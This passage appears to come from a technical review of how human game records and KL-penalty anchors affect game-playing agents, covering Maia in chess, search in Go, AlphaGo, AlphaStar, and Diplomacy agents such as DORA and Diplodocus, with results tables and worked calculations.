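Chess has enough rated games to repeat the comparison at many levels of human skill. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) built nine test sets of about 500,000 positions each, using games on the website Lichess by players rated from 1100 to 1900. The sets exclude each player's first five moves, which many people know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

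The Maia study compared three families of chess programs. Stockfish was a traditional engine that searched many moves ahead and scored positions with rules written by experts. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, learned from scratch by self-play. Maia, the family of models built for the study, used Leela's network design but learned to predict human moves and did no search. Each of the nine Maia models learned from 12 million games by players in one rating band.

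Stockfish matched between 33 and 41 percent of human moves, depending on its search depth and the players' rating. Five versions of Leela, from weakest to strongest, matched at most 26.3, 31.4, 37.1, 40.2 and 46.0 percent. Selected Maia models matched between 50.8 and 52.9 percent. Leela gained about 20 points as it grew stronger, without training on human moves, and the best Maia model was only about 7 points ahead of the strongest Leela.

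The engine families differ more clearly in how their match rates vary with player rating than in their average match rates. One version of Leela matched 40 percent of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Stockfish matched stronger players better, even when a shallow search limit made it weak, which suggests that a weakened engine's mistakes don't especially resemble those of a weak human player. Each Maia model did best near the rating it had trained on, and the one trained on 1900-rated players fell to 46 percent on players rated 1100.

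The strongest Leela chose the same move as the Maia model for 1900-rated players in 63 percent of positions, but the same move as the deepest Stockfish in only 47 percent, even though Leela and Stockfish are both strong engines. Maia and Leela share a network design, which may explain some of their agreement.

All the programs predicted human moves better when one move was clearly best, as when a player can recapture a piece. Maia's lead over Leela was about the same in these easy positions as in difficult ones. Maia also predicted large mistakes better than Leela did, so human data helped with more than the choice between equally good moves.

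### Why a little search helps and more hurts

Maia plays without tree search because search made its predictions of human moves less accurate. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that ten simulations of search lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Jacob and colleagues found that search raised the accuracy of the same Maia models when they changed c, the constant that controls how closely the search follows the network's initial move probabilities. They ran 50 simulations per move, using Maia in chess and their own network in Go.

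This kind of search acts like a penalty for moving away from the prior. Jacob and colleagues estimate the strength of the penalty as λ = c/√N, where N is the total number of visits to the moves. With 49 visits, λ is c/7, on a scale where a loss counts −1 and a win +1. The table shows results for the Maia model for 1900-rated players, tested on moves by players of that rating, and for the Go network, tested on moves by professionals. The win rates are against the same network without search, and draws count as half a win.

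| c | λ | Chess: match rate | Chess: win rate | Go: match rate | Go: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 1.4 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

At c = 1, the agents won more than 90 percent of their games and still predicted human moves better than the networks without search. At c = 0.5, they were slightly stronger but predicted human moves worse than the networks without search. In these games, both sides sampled moves from their probabilities, which hurts a network that gives some probability to blunders. When both sides favored their top choices more heavily, the win rates at c = 1 hardly changed, at 92.9 and 94.4 percent.

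Jacob and colleagues explain the improvement by noting that people plan ahead. A human-trained network outputs a move immediately, much as a player does by intuition. It may favor a natural-looking capture that loses a piece two moves later, while a good player works out the line and avoids the capture. The Maia model for 1900-rated players is hundreds of rating points weaker than the people it imitates. A short search removes some of the mistakes that the network makes but the people don't.

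If this is right, search should help most with players who plan more, and it does. The best setting added 0.2 points for players rated 1100, 0.5 for those rated 1500 and 1.1 for those rated 1900. For the 1900-rated players, it added 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in games with 15 minutes per player and 15 extra seconds per move, although the second figure comes from far fewer games.

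A calculation shows why more optimization then has the opposite effect. Suppose people choose move A 60 percent of the time and move B 40 percent, but B has the higher value. Under the penalty that tree search approximates, the agent chooses move a with probability λτ(a)/(α − Q(a)). The two moves are equally likely when α − Q is 1.2λ for A and 0.8λ for B, so B becomes more likely once its value exceeds A's by more than 0.4λ. That threshold is about 6 percentage points of expected score at c = 2 and about 1.4 points at c = 0.5.

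Good players often notice a difference of 6 points in winning chances. They are much less likely to notice one of 1.4 points, and 50 simulations may not measure it reliably. (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg count a loss of 10 points as a blunder.) With a weak penalty, the search therefore departs from human preferences because of differences that people don't notice and that may not be real.

As c falls, the agents' move probabilities stop improving as predictions of human play before their top choices do. Jacob and colleagues also measured the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the human move, which is lower for better predictions. In chess it fell from 1.440 without search to 1.418 at c = 2, then rose to 1.443 at c = 1 and 1.529 at c = 0.5. In Go it was also about the same at c = 1 as without search. The agents that won over 90 percent of their games while choosing the human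 move more often were thus no better than the agents without search at modeling the full range of human choices.

These experiments optimized each move by search, using values learned from human games, and did not train the networks further. They show that mild optimization can correct the errors of an imitation policy. Without an anchor, nothing keeps reinforcement learning from optimizing past that point. Under the idealized learning rule described earlier, λ keeps shrinking during training, so the agent would reach the most humanlike settings and then move past them.

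### Accuracy in 2026

Several chess models have since improved on Maia. *Maia-2* (2024) replaces Maia's nine separate models with a single network that covers all skill levels. Allie, introduced in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), processes a game as a sequence of moves, as a language model processes text. It also predicts how long a person would think about each move and searches longer when the predicted time is longer.

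The current best predictor of human moves is Maia-3, from *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026). *Chessformer* compares models on 884,049 positions from fast games played on Lichess in 2022. Maia-3 matched 57.1 percent of the players' moves without search. Allie matched 55.7 percent without search and 55.9 percent with it. GPT-3.5, a general language model, matched 53.7 percent. Maia-2 matched 52.0 percent, and the original Maia models matched 51.6 percent when each prediction came from the model closest to the player's rating.

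Some of the gain comes from giving the network the position's history. Maia-3 predicts human moves substantially better when its input includes the previous seven positions as well as the current one. Apart from a few rules, such as those on castling and repeated positions, the best move in chess does not depend on earlier moves. But people form plans and carry them out over several moves, and training an agent only to win does little to teach it this habit.

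A program's network design does not determine whether it plays like a person. Monroe and colleagues trained the same design on self-play games instead of human ones and made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) use a Leela network to predict human moves. They leave its weights unchanged and train additional layers that adjust its output to a written description of the players. The result is competitive with models built for human prediction, which suggests that a network can learn from self-play much of what it needs to predict people, even if its own moves differ from theirs.

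Maia-3 predicts the very best players' moves less reliably because its training data contain few of their games. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) combines it with Stockfish. Maia-3 proposes 16 moves, Stockfish scores them, and a small network trained on human games learns how much to change Maia-3's probabilities. Accuracy rose from 61.1 to 68.4 percent for players rated above 3000 on Lichess, and from 60.8 to 62.3 percent for those rated 2800 to 2900. It hardly changed for players rated 2500 to 2800, but in that range the system had Stockfish's scores only for the slower games.

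Some of this gain comes from extra training and a small adjustment for each player's style. To isolate the effect of search, Carlson trained two networks on the same data, one with Stockfish's scores and one without. The scores reduced prediction error by 2.3 percent for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 9.6 percent for those above 3000. The reduction was largest where Maia-3's top prediction was a serious mistake and the player played Stockfish's move instead, as the planning explanation predicts.

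Measurements at this level need careful checks on who was playing. Carlson removed computer accounts and accounts flagged mainly for cheating, which together had made 76 to 98 percent of the moves in the samples above 3000. Otherwise, the study would mostly have measured how well one chess program predicts another.

Even genuine top players may have memorized computer moves, which would also make Stockfish's scores useful for predicting them. Carlson tested this in Go, where professionals had no superhuman programs to study before AlphaGo. Carlson started with KataGo's human-trained network. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025) explains that this network predicts moves from the position, both players' ranks and the date of the game. Adding search reduced the prediction error by 1.8 percent for professional games from 2014 and 2015 and by 2.2 percent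 for games from 2025, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. Search made almost no difference for amateurs. Memorized computer moves therefore cannot be the main reason search helps to predict professionals.

### What the match rate misses

Because people disagree with one another, a program can match them more often than they match each other. If players split 60 to 40 between two moves, two players picked at random will agree 52 percent of the time. A program that always plays the more popular move will agree with a random player 60 percent of the time, even if no player chooses that move every time.

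Siu and Istead also report *expected accuracy*, the average probability that a model gives to the human move. This accounts for the model's confidence but still rewards overconfidence. In the same example, a model that divides its probability 60 to 40, exactly as people do, scores 52 percent, while one that gives all its probability to the popular move scores 60 percent. The logarithmic measure used by Jacob and colleagues ranks the first model higher.

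Individual style barely affects the match rate. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that training Maia-2 further on the games of particular players raised its average accuracy by only 0.5 percent. Many stylistic choices are between two common moves, and a program can miss a player's habits in those choices while predicting the player's other moves well.

The average also gives every move the same weight, although a few moves decide most games. Among players rated above 2800, Carlson found that Maia-3's top move was worse than Stockfish's by at least a pawn in about 5 percent of positions. In those positions, the players chose Maia-3's move roughly 31 percent of the time and Stockfish's roughly 35 percent. If one agent always played Maia-3's move in those positions and another always played Stockfish's, their overall match rates would differ by only about 0.2 percentage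 points, but the first agent would give away at least a pawn's worth about once every 20 moves.

These tests all use positions from games between people. After each prediction, the test moves to the next position in the human game, even if the agent would have played something else. If each match were independent, an agent that matches 57 percent of moves would follow a recorded game for ten of its own moves in a row less than half a percent of the time. Another person would also soon leave the recorded game, but would probably reach positions that are familiar to human players, and the match rate doesn't show whether the agent would do the same.

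The chess tests also leave out much of the opening to avoid rewarding memorization. Many openings are about equally good, so an agent could keep human habits there with little effect on its results. The opening is also where an agent can first depart from familiar play. AlphaGo Zero came to prefer corner sequences that professionals had not known, and tests on older professional games would rarely include the positions that follow from them.

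## Removing or adding human data in AlphaGo and AlphaStar

Match rates describe finished programs, but researchers can find out what human games contributed to a program by training similar agents with and without those games. DeepMind published such comparisons for Go and StarCraft II, both two-player zero-sum games. The comparisons measured how well the agents played, so they provide only indirect evidence about humanlike behavior.

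### The human prior in the first AlphaGo

DeepMind trained the 2016 AlphaGo in three stages. The first stage, which took about three weeks, trained a network to imitate human moves. In positions it had not seen before, the network chose the human's move 57.0 percent of the time. DeepMind also fitted a much simpler policy to human games. It chose the human's move only 24.2 percent of the time, but it took 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds, so the program could use it to play a position out to the end of the game.

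For the second stage, DeepMind copied the imitation network and trained the copy for one day on 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. The copy learned from its wins and losses through a *policy gradient* method. It beat the original in more than 80 percent of games. Without search, it won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. The best earlier network trained only on human games had won 11 percent against Pachi.

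The third stage trained the value network to predict who would win if the reinforcement-learned network played both sides. Each of its 30 million training positions came from a different game. The imitation network played the game up to a random point, the program made one random legal move, and the reinforcement-learned network played the rest. The outcomes therefore came from self-play, but the positions were close to those humanlike play produces.

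In a match, AlphaGo's tree search evaluated each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a fast playout. The search's prior over moves came from the imitation network. The program played worse when the prior came from the reinforcement-learned network, even though that network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose among a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

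This could matter for a program that searches. Suppose the human prior gives move A 40 percent and move B 30 percent, and reinforcement learning changes these to 97 and 1 percent. If the position is even and neither move looks better so far, the search tries B on its second simulation with the human prior, but only after about 97 simulations with the reinforcement-learned one. It would take about 10,000 simulations to reach a line that depends on two such neglected moves in a row. Neglecting B does little harm when a program plays without search and A is usually better, but a program that searches can find the positions where B is better only if it tries B.

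The value network, however, worked better in the search when it was trained on games played by the reinforcement-learned policy than on games played by the imitation policy. The best program therefore used the policy trained on human games to propose moves, and evaluated them largely with a value network trained on self-play games.

Silver and colleagues also removed parts of the program to see how much each mattered. The complete program was rated 2,890. The rating fell to 2,416 without the value network and to 2,177 without the fast playouts, which used the simple policy fitted to human games. The second drop overstates the value of the human data, because removing the playouts also removes one of the program's two ways of evaluating a position.

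AlphaGo used its reinforcement-learned policy network only to generate training games for the value network, not to choose moves in matches. That network would best show what a human-initialized policy keeps after self-play. The version that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, and played the famous move 37 against him, kept most of this design. Any humanlike moves these programs made could have come straight from the prior learned from human games, so they are weak evidence that human habits survive reinforcement learning.

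### AlphaGo Master against AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Master is a better test of human initialization, because the policy that learned from self-play also guided its search. In January 2017, Master won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. Silver and colleagues compared it with the larger version of AlphaGo Zero, which had trained for 40 days on 29 million self-play games. With five seconds per move, Zero's rating was 5,185 and Master's was 4,858. That 327-point gap corresponds to an expected win rate of about 87 percent for Zero. In a match with a two-hour time control, Zero beat Master 89 games to 11.

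The result does not isolate the effect of the human games, because Master also had handcrafted inputs, such as the number of stones a move would capture, and its search still used fast playouts. Any of these differences could have held it back. A controlled test would train two programs with the same inputs, search, network size and number of self-play games, and vary only the starting weights. It would also repeat each training run, since two runs of the same program can end at different strengths.

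AlphaGo Zero quickly surpassed the network that only imitated people, which suggests that self-play works better than imitation alone, but not that starting self-play from an imitation policy is harmful. When Silver and colleagues warn that expert data may put a ceiling on performance, they are also referring to systems that only imitate.

The match does show that a program can reach superhuman strength in Go without human games, and that Master's head start did not keep it ahead. This agrees with the theory of self-play in two-player zero-sum games.

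The study gives no match rate for Master, but game records could help fill this gap. A researcher could run a network trained on human games over the games between Master and Zero and count how often it predicts each side's moves. If it predicted Master's moves clearly more often, Master's play probably still reflected some of its initial training on human games, although its lower strength and handcrafted inputs might also contribute to the difference.

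### Three uses of human games in AlphaStar

In StarCraft II, each player chooses one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), gathers resources, constructs buildings and trains an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. Both players act continuously, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and took thousands of actions in a typical game before receiving any reward for winning.

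Trial and error works badly under these conditions. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, it loses more often, so training discourages it from building them long before it has learned to use them. DeepMind's own account of the project, *AlphaStar* (2019), says that a system without prior knowledge would have "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies.

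AlphaStar's training used human games to produce a network that supplied the initial weights and later served as the anchor for the KL penalty. This network first learned to imitate the full set of recorded games, then 16,000 wins by players rated above 6,200. The second round raised its win rate against the game's built-in "Elite" opponent from 87 to 96 percent in Protoss games.

The remaining use of human data was a reward for following human strategies. At the start of a training game, the program could pick a human game at random and extract a summary of one player's strategy, called z. This summary listed the first 20 buildings and units in order, along with all the kinds of units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. The agent received z as an input and earned extra reward for matching it. The reward for the build order depended on how many insertions, deletions and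 replacements would turn the agent's list into the human one, and the reward for the rest of the summary depended on how many entries differed. Each of these rewards was active only a quarter of the time. The agent also trained without z, free to choose its own strategy, and it played its rated games against people this way.

Human play also came back into AlphaStar's training through its opponents. DeepMind trained 12 agents together in a league. Three *main agents*, one for each race, learned to beat every agent in the league. The other nine, called *exploiters*, searched for weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league. DeepMind regularly reset the exploiters to the weights of the imitation network, so the main agents kept meeting opponents that had recently started from human play.

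### What each use added

Vinyals and colleagues tested how much each use of human data mattered by running an *ablation*, an experiment that compares versions of a system with and without particular parts. They used only Protoss agents on one map and left out the exploiters. Reinforcement learning ran for at most 10¹⁰ steps, which would take two to three days at the speed of the full 44-day run.

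| Use of human data | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| None, reinforcement learning from scratch | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Human starting weights, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the KL penalty and build-order statistics | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that never acts is rated 0. The game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent is rated 418, and its Elite opponent 603. The agent trained from scratch was therefore much weaker than the easiest built-in opponent in the comparison.

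Earlier experiments had similar results. *StarCraft II* (2017), which introduced the game as a challenge for reinforcement learning, reported that standard agents could not learn to beat the easiest built-in opponent in the full game. But the from-scratch run in the AlphaStar ablation was short and rewarded only winning, so it doesn't show what a much longer run could achieve.

Designers of other agents made exploration easier by supplying some of the guidance that AlphaStar took from game records. An earlier StarCraft II agent from Tencent learned by reinforcement learning to choose among high-level actions that its designers had defined. OpenAI Five learned the team game Dota 2 by self-play and defeated professionals, but Vinyals and colleagues note that it relied on handcrafted rewards and played under simplified rules.

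Starting from human weights made a large difference, but reinforcement learning without a penalty added only 84 rating points to what imitation had achieved. Adding the penalty raised the rating by another 380. In theory, an agent gives up some reward to stay near its anchor, but the theory compares the best possible policies with and without the penalty. A real learner may never find the best policy, so it can end up stronger if the penalty helps it explore.

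DeepMind's explanation is that some strategies are easier to improve than others. Reinforcement learning concentrates on the easy ones, and the rest look worse because the agent stops practicing them. Suppose people use two strategies equally often, and an agent currently wins 55 percent of its games with the first and 45 percent with the second. Without a penalty, training shifts the agent toward the first strategy until it hardly ever tries the second. With λ = 0.1 and a win worth 1, the best policy under the penalty still uses the second strategy in 27 percent of games. If practice would eventually raise the second strategy's win rate to 65 percent, only the penalized agent is likely to practice it enough to reach that rate.

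The choice of test opponents also favored versatile agents. The opponents included early agents from the full league and agents trained to follow particular strategies, such as an early attack with flying units. An agent that was very good at only one strategy could do badly against this group.

Each version after the third added to the one before it, so the experiment does not show how the penalty would affect an agent with random starting weights, or how the build-order rewards would affect an agent without the penalty. Those rewards added 140 points to an agent that already used human data in both other ways. Adding the same parts in a different order might have changed the gain from each.

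These numbers don't measure how closely the agents played like people. A rating of 1,400 is consistent with an agent that still made mostly human choices, but also with one that kept a human range of strategies and carried them out in its own way. AlphaStar's penalty was used for exploration, as Jacob and colleagues also note. An anchor chosen for that purpose has worked once the agent has tried enough strategies, whether or not the final policy resembles the anchor.

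### AlphaStar's ratings against people

DeepMind also tested AlphaStar on Battle.net, the game's official online ranking, using anonymous accounts against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment. Battle.net ratings use a different scale from the test Elo. After imitation alone, AlphaStar's rating averaged 3,699 across the three races, above 84 percent of ranked players. After 27 days of league training, it was in the top 0.5 percent. At the end of training, it was rated 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, above 99.8 percent of ranked players and in Grandmaster, the highest division.

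All the agents trained by reinforcement learning in this test had trained with the penalty and the build-order rewards. The ratings therefore show how much league training added to imitation, but not how an agent trained without the penalty would have done against people. The final version played only 30 games with each race, and because the accounts were anonymous, opponents had little chance to learn its weaknesses between games.

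Some of AlphaStar's resemblance to people came from the rules it played under. It could take at most 22 actions in five seconds, and it had to move a camera to see each part of the map in detail. An agent trained from scratch under the same rules would have the same limits.

Vinyals and colleagues do attribute one aspect of AlphaStar's behavior to the prior it learned from human data. The interface still allowed actions that people find difficult, such as selecting any set of units wherever they are, but the agent did not seem to exploit this. Their evidence is a statement by Dario Wünsch, a professional player and coauthor of the paper, who found its control precise but not superhuman. They do not compare AlphaStar with an agent trained without the prior.

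### Later StarCraft agents

Other teams soon rebuilt parts of AlphaStar with fewer computers. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) used about 18,000 human games and a single PC, and found that reinforcement learning significantly improved its agent after imitation. Two larger projects, TStarBot-X and SCC, kept all three of AlphaStar's uses of human games. They show what can happen to human strategies while a penalty is in force, but they can't test the from-scratch result.

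*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong et al., 2020) describes a Zerg agent from Tencent. The team first copied AlphaStar's method as closely as it could, processing game data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, a Zergling rush or a Roach push. The imitation network, the penalty and the rewards for following human strategies were all in place but did not keep the agent's strategies varied.

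To restore variety, Han and colleagues trained the imitation agent further on six separate sets of human games, each featuring a particular unit or strategy. They used the resulting agents as starting points for exploiters. These exploiters used many more kinds of units, and the main agent became stronger and harder to exploit. The team also wrote rules for a few important situations, such as which building to construct after seeing enemy aircraft, and penalized the main agent for breaking them.

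Han and colleagues also concluded that an anchor can hold an agent back. Their imitation agent was weaker than AlphaStar's, which they attribute to a smaller network and to training data from Zerg games only. They argue that keeping the main agent close to such a weak player would prevent it from improving efficiently. For the last 15 days of a 57-day run, they added a penalty for departing, during the first four minutes of each game, from a version of the agent saved about 12 hours earlier. The agents then improved much faster, but this moving reference does not tie them to human play. The team didn't compare agents with and without the fixed penalty for departing from the imitation agent, so its view that a weak anchor slows learning is plausible but untested.

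The final agents beat two players from the Master division 11–0 and 13–0, and two from Grandmaster 7–0 and 4–1. Neither of the Master players specialized in Zerg, the race they had to play.

AlphaStar's own range of strategies may also have been narrow in some matchups. Han and colleagues counted the units in its published games against people and found that its Zerg agent relied on only four kinds in matches between two Zerg players: Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens. They caution that these games may not represent its training.

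In *SCC*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2021) trained a Terran agent called StarCraft Commander on a single map. They said they included the KL penalty to keep the agent from deviating from human play. The main agents ended more than 1,500 Elo points above the imitation agent they started from. In June 2020 the final version beat two professional champions 2–0 each. It won one of these matches with a large force of landed Vikings, aircraft that can also fight on the ground. Human players had seldom used this strategy, but some adopted it afterwards. An agent can thus develop unusual strategies even with this penalty.

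Reinforcement learning can also fail to recover a common human strategy. The reaper rush is a popular early Terran attack that works well when executed precisely. Wang and colleagues found that exploiters rewarded only for winning had great difficulty discovering and executing such strategies, even though they had started from human play. The exploiters succeeded after the team started them from the current main agent and rewarded them for following the build statistics of human games that featured the attack. The main agent then learned to defend against it.

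Before reinforcement learning, SCC's developers also compared 400 games that the imitation agent played against itself with 400 human games on the same map. The two groups had similar distributions for the number of bases, workers and barracks and for the share of basic infantry in the army. The developers did not repeat the comparison on the final agents, so it does not show whether the penalty preserved these habits.

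During reinforcement learning, SCC's average rate of actions rose from about 250 to about 400 per minute, and its peak rate rose from below 600 to below 1,000, even though the penalty was in force throughout. Wang and colleagues consider the final rates comparable to those of top players, and they suspect that the agent stayed below the limits of its interface because it had learned from human games.

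## Training with and without a human anchor in Diplomacy, Hanabi and driving

In seven-player Diplomacy, the cooperative card game Hanabi and driving, an agent's results depend on how well its actions fit with everyone else's, unlike in Go or one-on-one StarCraft II. Researchers have trained agents with and without human data in all three settings, then tested them among partners that behave roughly like people.

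### DORA with one opponent and with six

DORA, the Diplomacy agent trained from scratch, finds good orders by varying the ones it already has. On each turn of a self-play game, it starts from an equilibrium among up to 50 proposed actions per player. It then creates about 1,000 variations, each by taking one of these actions and changing the orders of units near one place on the map. If a variation would score clearly better against the other players' equilibrium policies, DORA adds it to the proposed actions and recomputes the equilibrium. The policy network learns to propose the actions in the final equilibrium, and the value network learns to predict the resulting score.

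Missing a single action can hurt an agent's play. In one two-player game, an earlier version of the agent, playing France, overrated its position because it had overlooked two actions that human players quickly found among Austria's more than four million legal ones.

Bakhtin and colleagues invited leading players of the two-player variant to face the finished agent, DORA. Five accepted, ranked between 1st and 29th on the website webDiplomacy, and they could practice against DORA as often as they liked. In 26 official games, DORA won all 13 as Austria and averaged 73 percent as France, the harder side. Its overall average was 78 percent after a correction for the luck in its own random choices. None of the five players had a winning record against it.

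DORA was superhuman in this variant, but an agent trained only to exploit it won 90.5 percent of their games. Self-play had therefore not brought DORA close to the equilibrium that the theory describes.

The results looked very different with seven players. Bakhtin and colleagues tested DORA against DipNet, which only imitates human games; SearchBot, which adds a one-turn search to networks trained on human games; and DNVI-NPU, which chose from a human list of actions throughout training. In each test, one copy of an agent played six copies of another, so an agent as good as its opponents would score 14.3 percent.

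| Agents A and B | A alone among six Bs | B alone among six As |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot and DipNet | 49.4% | 0.8% |
| DNVI-NPU and SearchBot | 36.3% | 0.5% |
| DORA and DipNet | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| DORA and SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| DORA and DNVI-NPU | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| Two training runs of DORA | 7.5% | 3.2% |

When one agent is stronger than another, it does well alone against six copies of the weaker one, and the weaker one does badly when the roles are reversed. SearchBot and DipNet fit this pattern. But DORA and SearchBot each scored below 14.3 percent when playing alone against six copies of the other. The same is true of DORA and DNVI-NPU, and even of two DORA agents that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play had settled on different equilibria, each with its own ways of cooperating.

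Weak play explains part of DORA's low score among SearchBots. An earlier agent trained from scratch without the search for variations scored 3.5 percent among them, and 8.0 percent after a short period of further training with that search. But weakness cannot explain why a lone SearchBot did so badly among six DORAs. If DORA were merely a poor player, SearchBot should have done well, as it did among DipNets.

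DORA beat the even share among DipNets, so good tactics can make up for unfamiliar conventions when the opponents are weak enough. But its success was modest, since an imitation network of the same design, without search or reinforcement learning, did about as well, scoring 23.4 percent among DipNets.

The two-player and seven-player agents differed in network size as well as number of opponents. Bakhtin and colleagues used a smaller network for seven-player games because they take longer and need more computation. A larger network might have played better, but it would have had no more incentive to follow human conventions.

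### Human starting weights without a penalty

Bakhtin and colleagues tested DNVI-NPU and DNVI, the human-initialized counterpart of DORA, at different points in training. If human starting weights were enough to preserve human conventions, DNVI should have remained a good match for humanlike players. The scores below are for one agent playing with six DipNets or six SearchBots, with standard errors of about 1.5 to 2.6 points.

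| Agent | Training updates | Among DipNets | Among SearchBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-trained networks with search | none | 48.1% | 13.9% |
| DORA | 600,000 | 22.8% | 11.0% |
| DNVI | 100,000 | 30.6% | 20.5% |
| DNVI | 300,000 | 25.3% | 18.6% |
| DNVI-NPU | 50,000 | 45.6% | 36.3% |
| DNVI-NPU | 100,000 | 41.4% | 34.3% |
| DNVI-NPU | 300,000 | 35.9% | 28.4% |

The agent in the first row has the same network design as the others and searches during play, but it was not trained with reinforcement learning. It scored 48.1 percent among DipNets. After 300,000 updates of self-play, DNVI scored about half that. Self-play had made DNVI somewhat better against SearchBots but much worse against DipNets, which only imitate people, most likely because it had moved away from human play.

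Some benefit of the human start remained. DNVI still scored higher than DORA among SearchBots after 300,000 updates, although DORA had trained for twice as long. The two agents differed in how they explored new actions, so the starting weights may not explain the whole gap.

In DNVI-NPU, the copies could not learn to play orders that the human network would never suggest. They could still change how often they chose each suggested order, and the value network learned from the resulting games, so play could still drift. DNVI-NPU did best after only 50,000 updates. Its scores against both kinds of opponent then fell by 8 to 10 points, more than chance would readily explain. Stopping early therefore helped, and under the idealized learning rule described earlier, it has the same effect as a stronger penalty.

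The agent was weaker when its actions were restricted to human suggestions in test games as well as in training. After 50,000 updates, a version that took its suggestions from the human network in test games scored 25.7 percent among SearchBots, compared with 36.3 percent for the version that used its trained network. The best result came from limiting players to human suggestions during training and then letting the agent use its trained network in test games.

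Bakhtin and colleagues later retrained DORA, DNVI and DNVI-NPU with the same network design as Diplodocus and tested them all among a mixed population of other agents. HedgeBot, which searches with networks trained on human play and without reinforcement learning, serves as a baseline.

| Agent | Human influence during reinforcement learning | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% |
| HedgeBot | No reinforcement learning | 14% |
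| DNVI | Starting weights | 15% |
| BRBot | Starting weights, opponents that play the imitation policy | 18% |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting weights, human list of actions | 20% |
| Diplodocus-High | Starting weights, KL penalty | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Starting weights, KL penalty | 29% |

Each score has a standard error of about 1 point, so DNVI's leads over DORA and HedgeBot could be due to chance. Against these opponents, reinforcement learning from human starting weights added almost nothing when the agent was not held near those weights. Diplodocus also started from human weights, but it scored nearly twice as high as DNVI.

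The choice of opponents probably favored Diplodocus. Seven of the eight agents in the population relied on networks trained on human games, and the eighth had trained by self-play with a strong penalty. Five of the eight used DiL-piKL, the algorithm Diplodocus uses to predict other players. Diplodocus was therefore playing against opponents much like those it simulates, and human players might resemble the simulated ones less closely.

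The test also favored agents that cooperate well with their own copies, because Bakhtin and colleagues drew all seven players for each game at random from the eight agents plus the one under test. About a third of the games would have included at least two copies of the tested agent. DORA plays very well with copies of itself, but it came last among the agents in the table despite this advantage.

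### The players Diplodocus expects

During training, the simulated players of Diplodocus-High draw their anchor strength λ from 0.01 and 0.1, and those of Diplodocus-Low from 0.0001 and 0.1. The policy network learns to predict play at a randomly chosen λ, so it proposes both ordinary human orders and more optimized ones. Bakhtin and colleagues found that this variety made DORA's extra search for actions unnecessary.

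In games, both versions use the same settings. They model every player with λ values of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, each equally likely, and choose their own move with λ = 0.0001. On the first turn, they model players with values from 0.01 to about 0.3 and choose their own move with λ = 0.01. Bakhtin and colleagues made this exception so that the agent would play a wider range of openings, closer to those of people. "High" and "Low" therefore describe how the two agents trained, and neither follows the anchor more closely when it plays.

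Suppose people choose order A ten times as often as order B, but B is better by one percentage point of the final score. A player with λ = 0.1 still chooses A about nine times as often as B. With λ = 0.01, A is still nearly four times as likely. With λ = 0.0001, the player chooses B practically every time. So after the first turn, the anchor directly affects the agent's own choice only when two orders are almost exactly equal in value.

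Human play still shapes that choice, because the value of an order depends on what the other players do. In the earlier example of two allies attacking a province, if the simulated ally follows the human arrangement 90 percent of the time, even an agent that maximizes only its score will follow it too.

The anchor thus affected Diplodocus mainly through the agent's model of the other players. It also affected the value network, which learned from games among players with large and small λ and therefore estimates how a game will turn out if play continues in a strong but humanlike way.

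An agent's results also depend on how well its training opponents play. BRBot, which trained against the imitation policy, scored only 18 percent in the mixed population. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that people make very bad moves less often than the imitation policy does. An agent that trains only against that policy learns to count on mistakes that better players won't make. The simulated players in DiL-piKL make fewer of these mistakes.

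Replacing Hedge (the same kind of search without a penalty) with DiL-piKL during play greatly improved the score when the networks had trained by reinforcement learning with DiL-piKL. It hardly changed the score when they had trained purely on human games. The agent needed to learn the values of positions among humanlike players before its search could make good use of the human model.

Bakhtin and colleagues also measured drift from human play directly, using several agents saved at various stages of training. They calculated each policy network's move-match rate on about 630 human games that the imitation policy had not trained on. They then had each agent play against six HedgeBots, with the same search settings for every agent. DORA and DNVI moved away from human play as training continued. Diplodocus-High kept a high move-match rate while its score against the HedgeBots rose substantially,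 and it finished far ahead of DORA and DNVI on both measures.

DNVI is the more informative comparison because it began with the same kind of human-trained policy as Diplodocus and lost much of its resemblance to people. But the accuracy figures describe the policy networks without search. Diplodocus-High's network is trained to predict play at λ = 0.1 about half the time and at λ = 0.01 the rest, which directly rewards it for staying fairly close to the anchor. In games, the agent chooses moves by search with λ = 0.0001, and those moves could match people's less often. The experiment shows that a penalty can preserve a good model of human play inside a strong agent, but not that the agent's own moves remained human.

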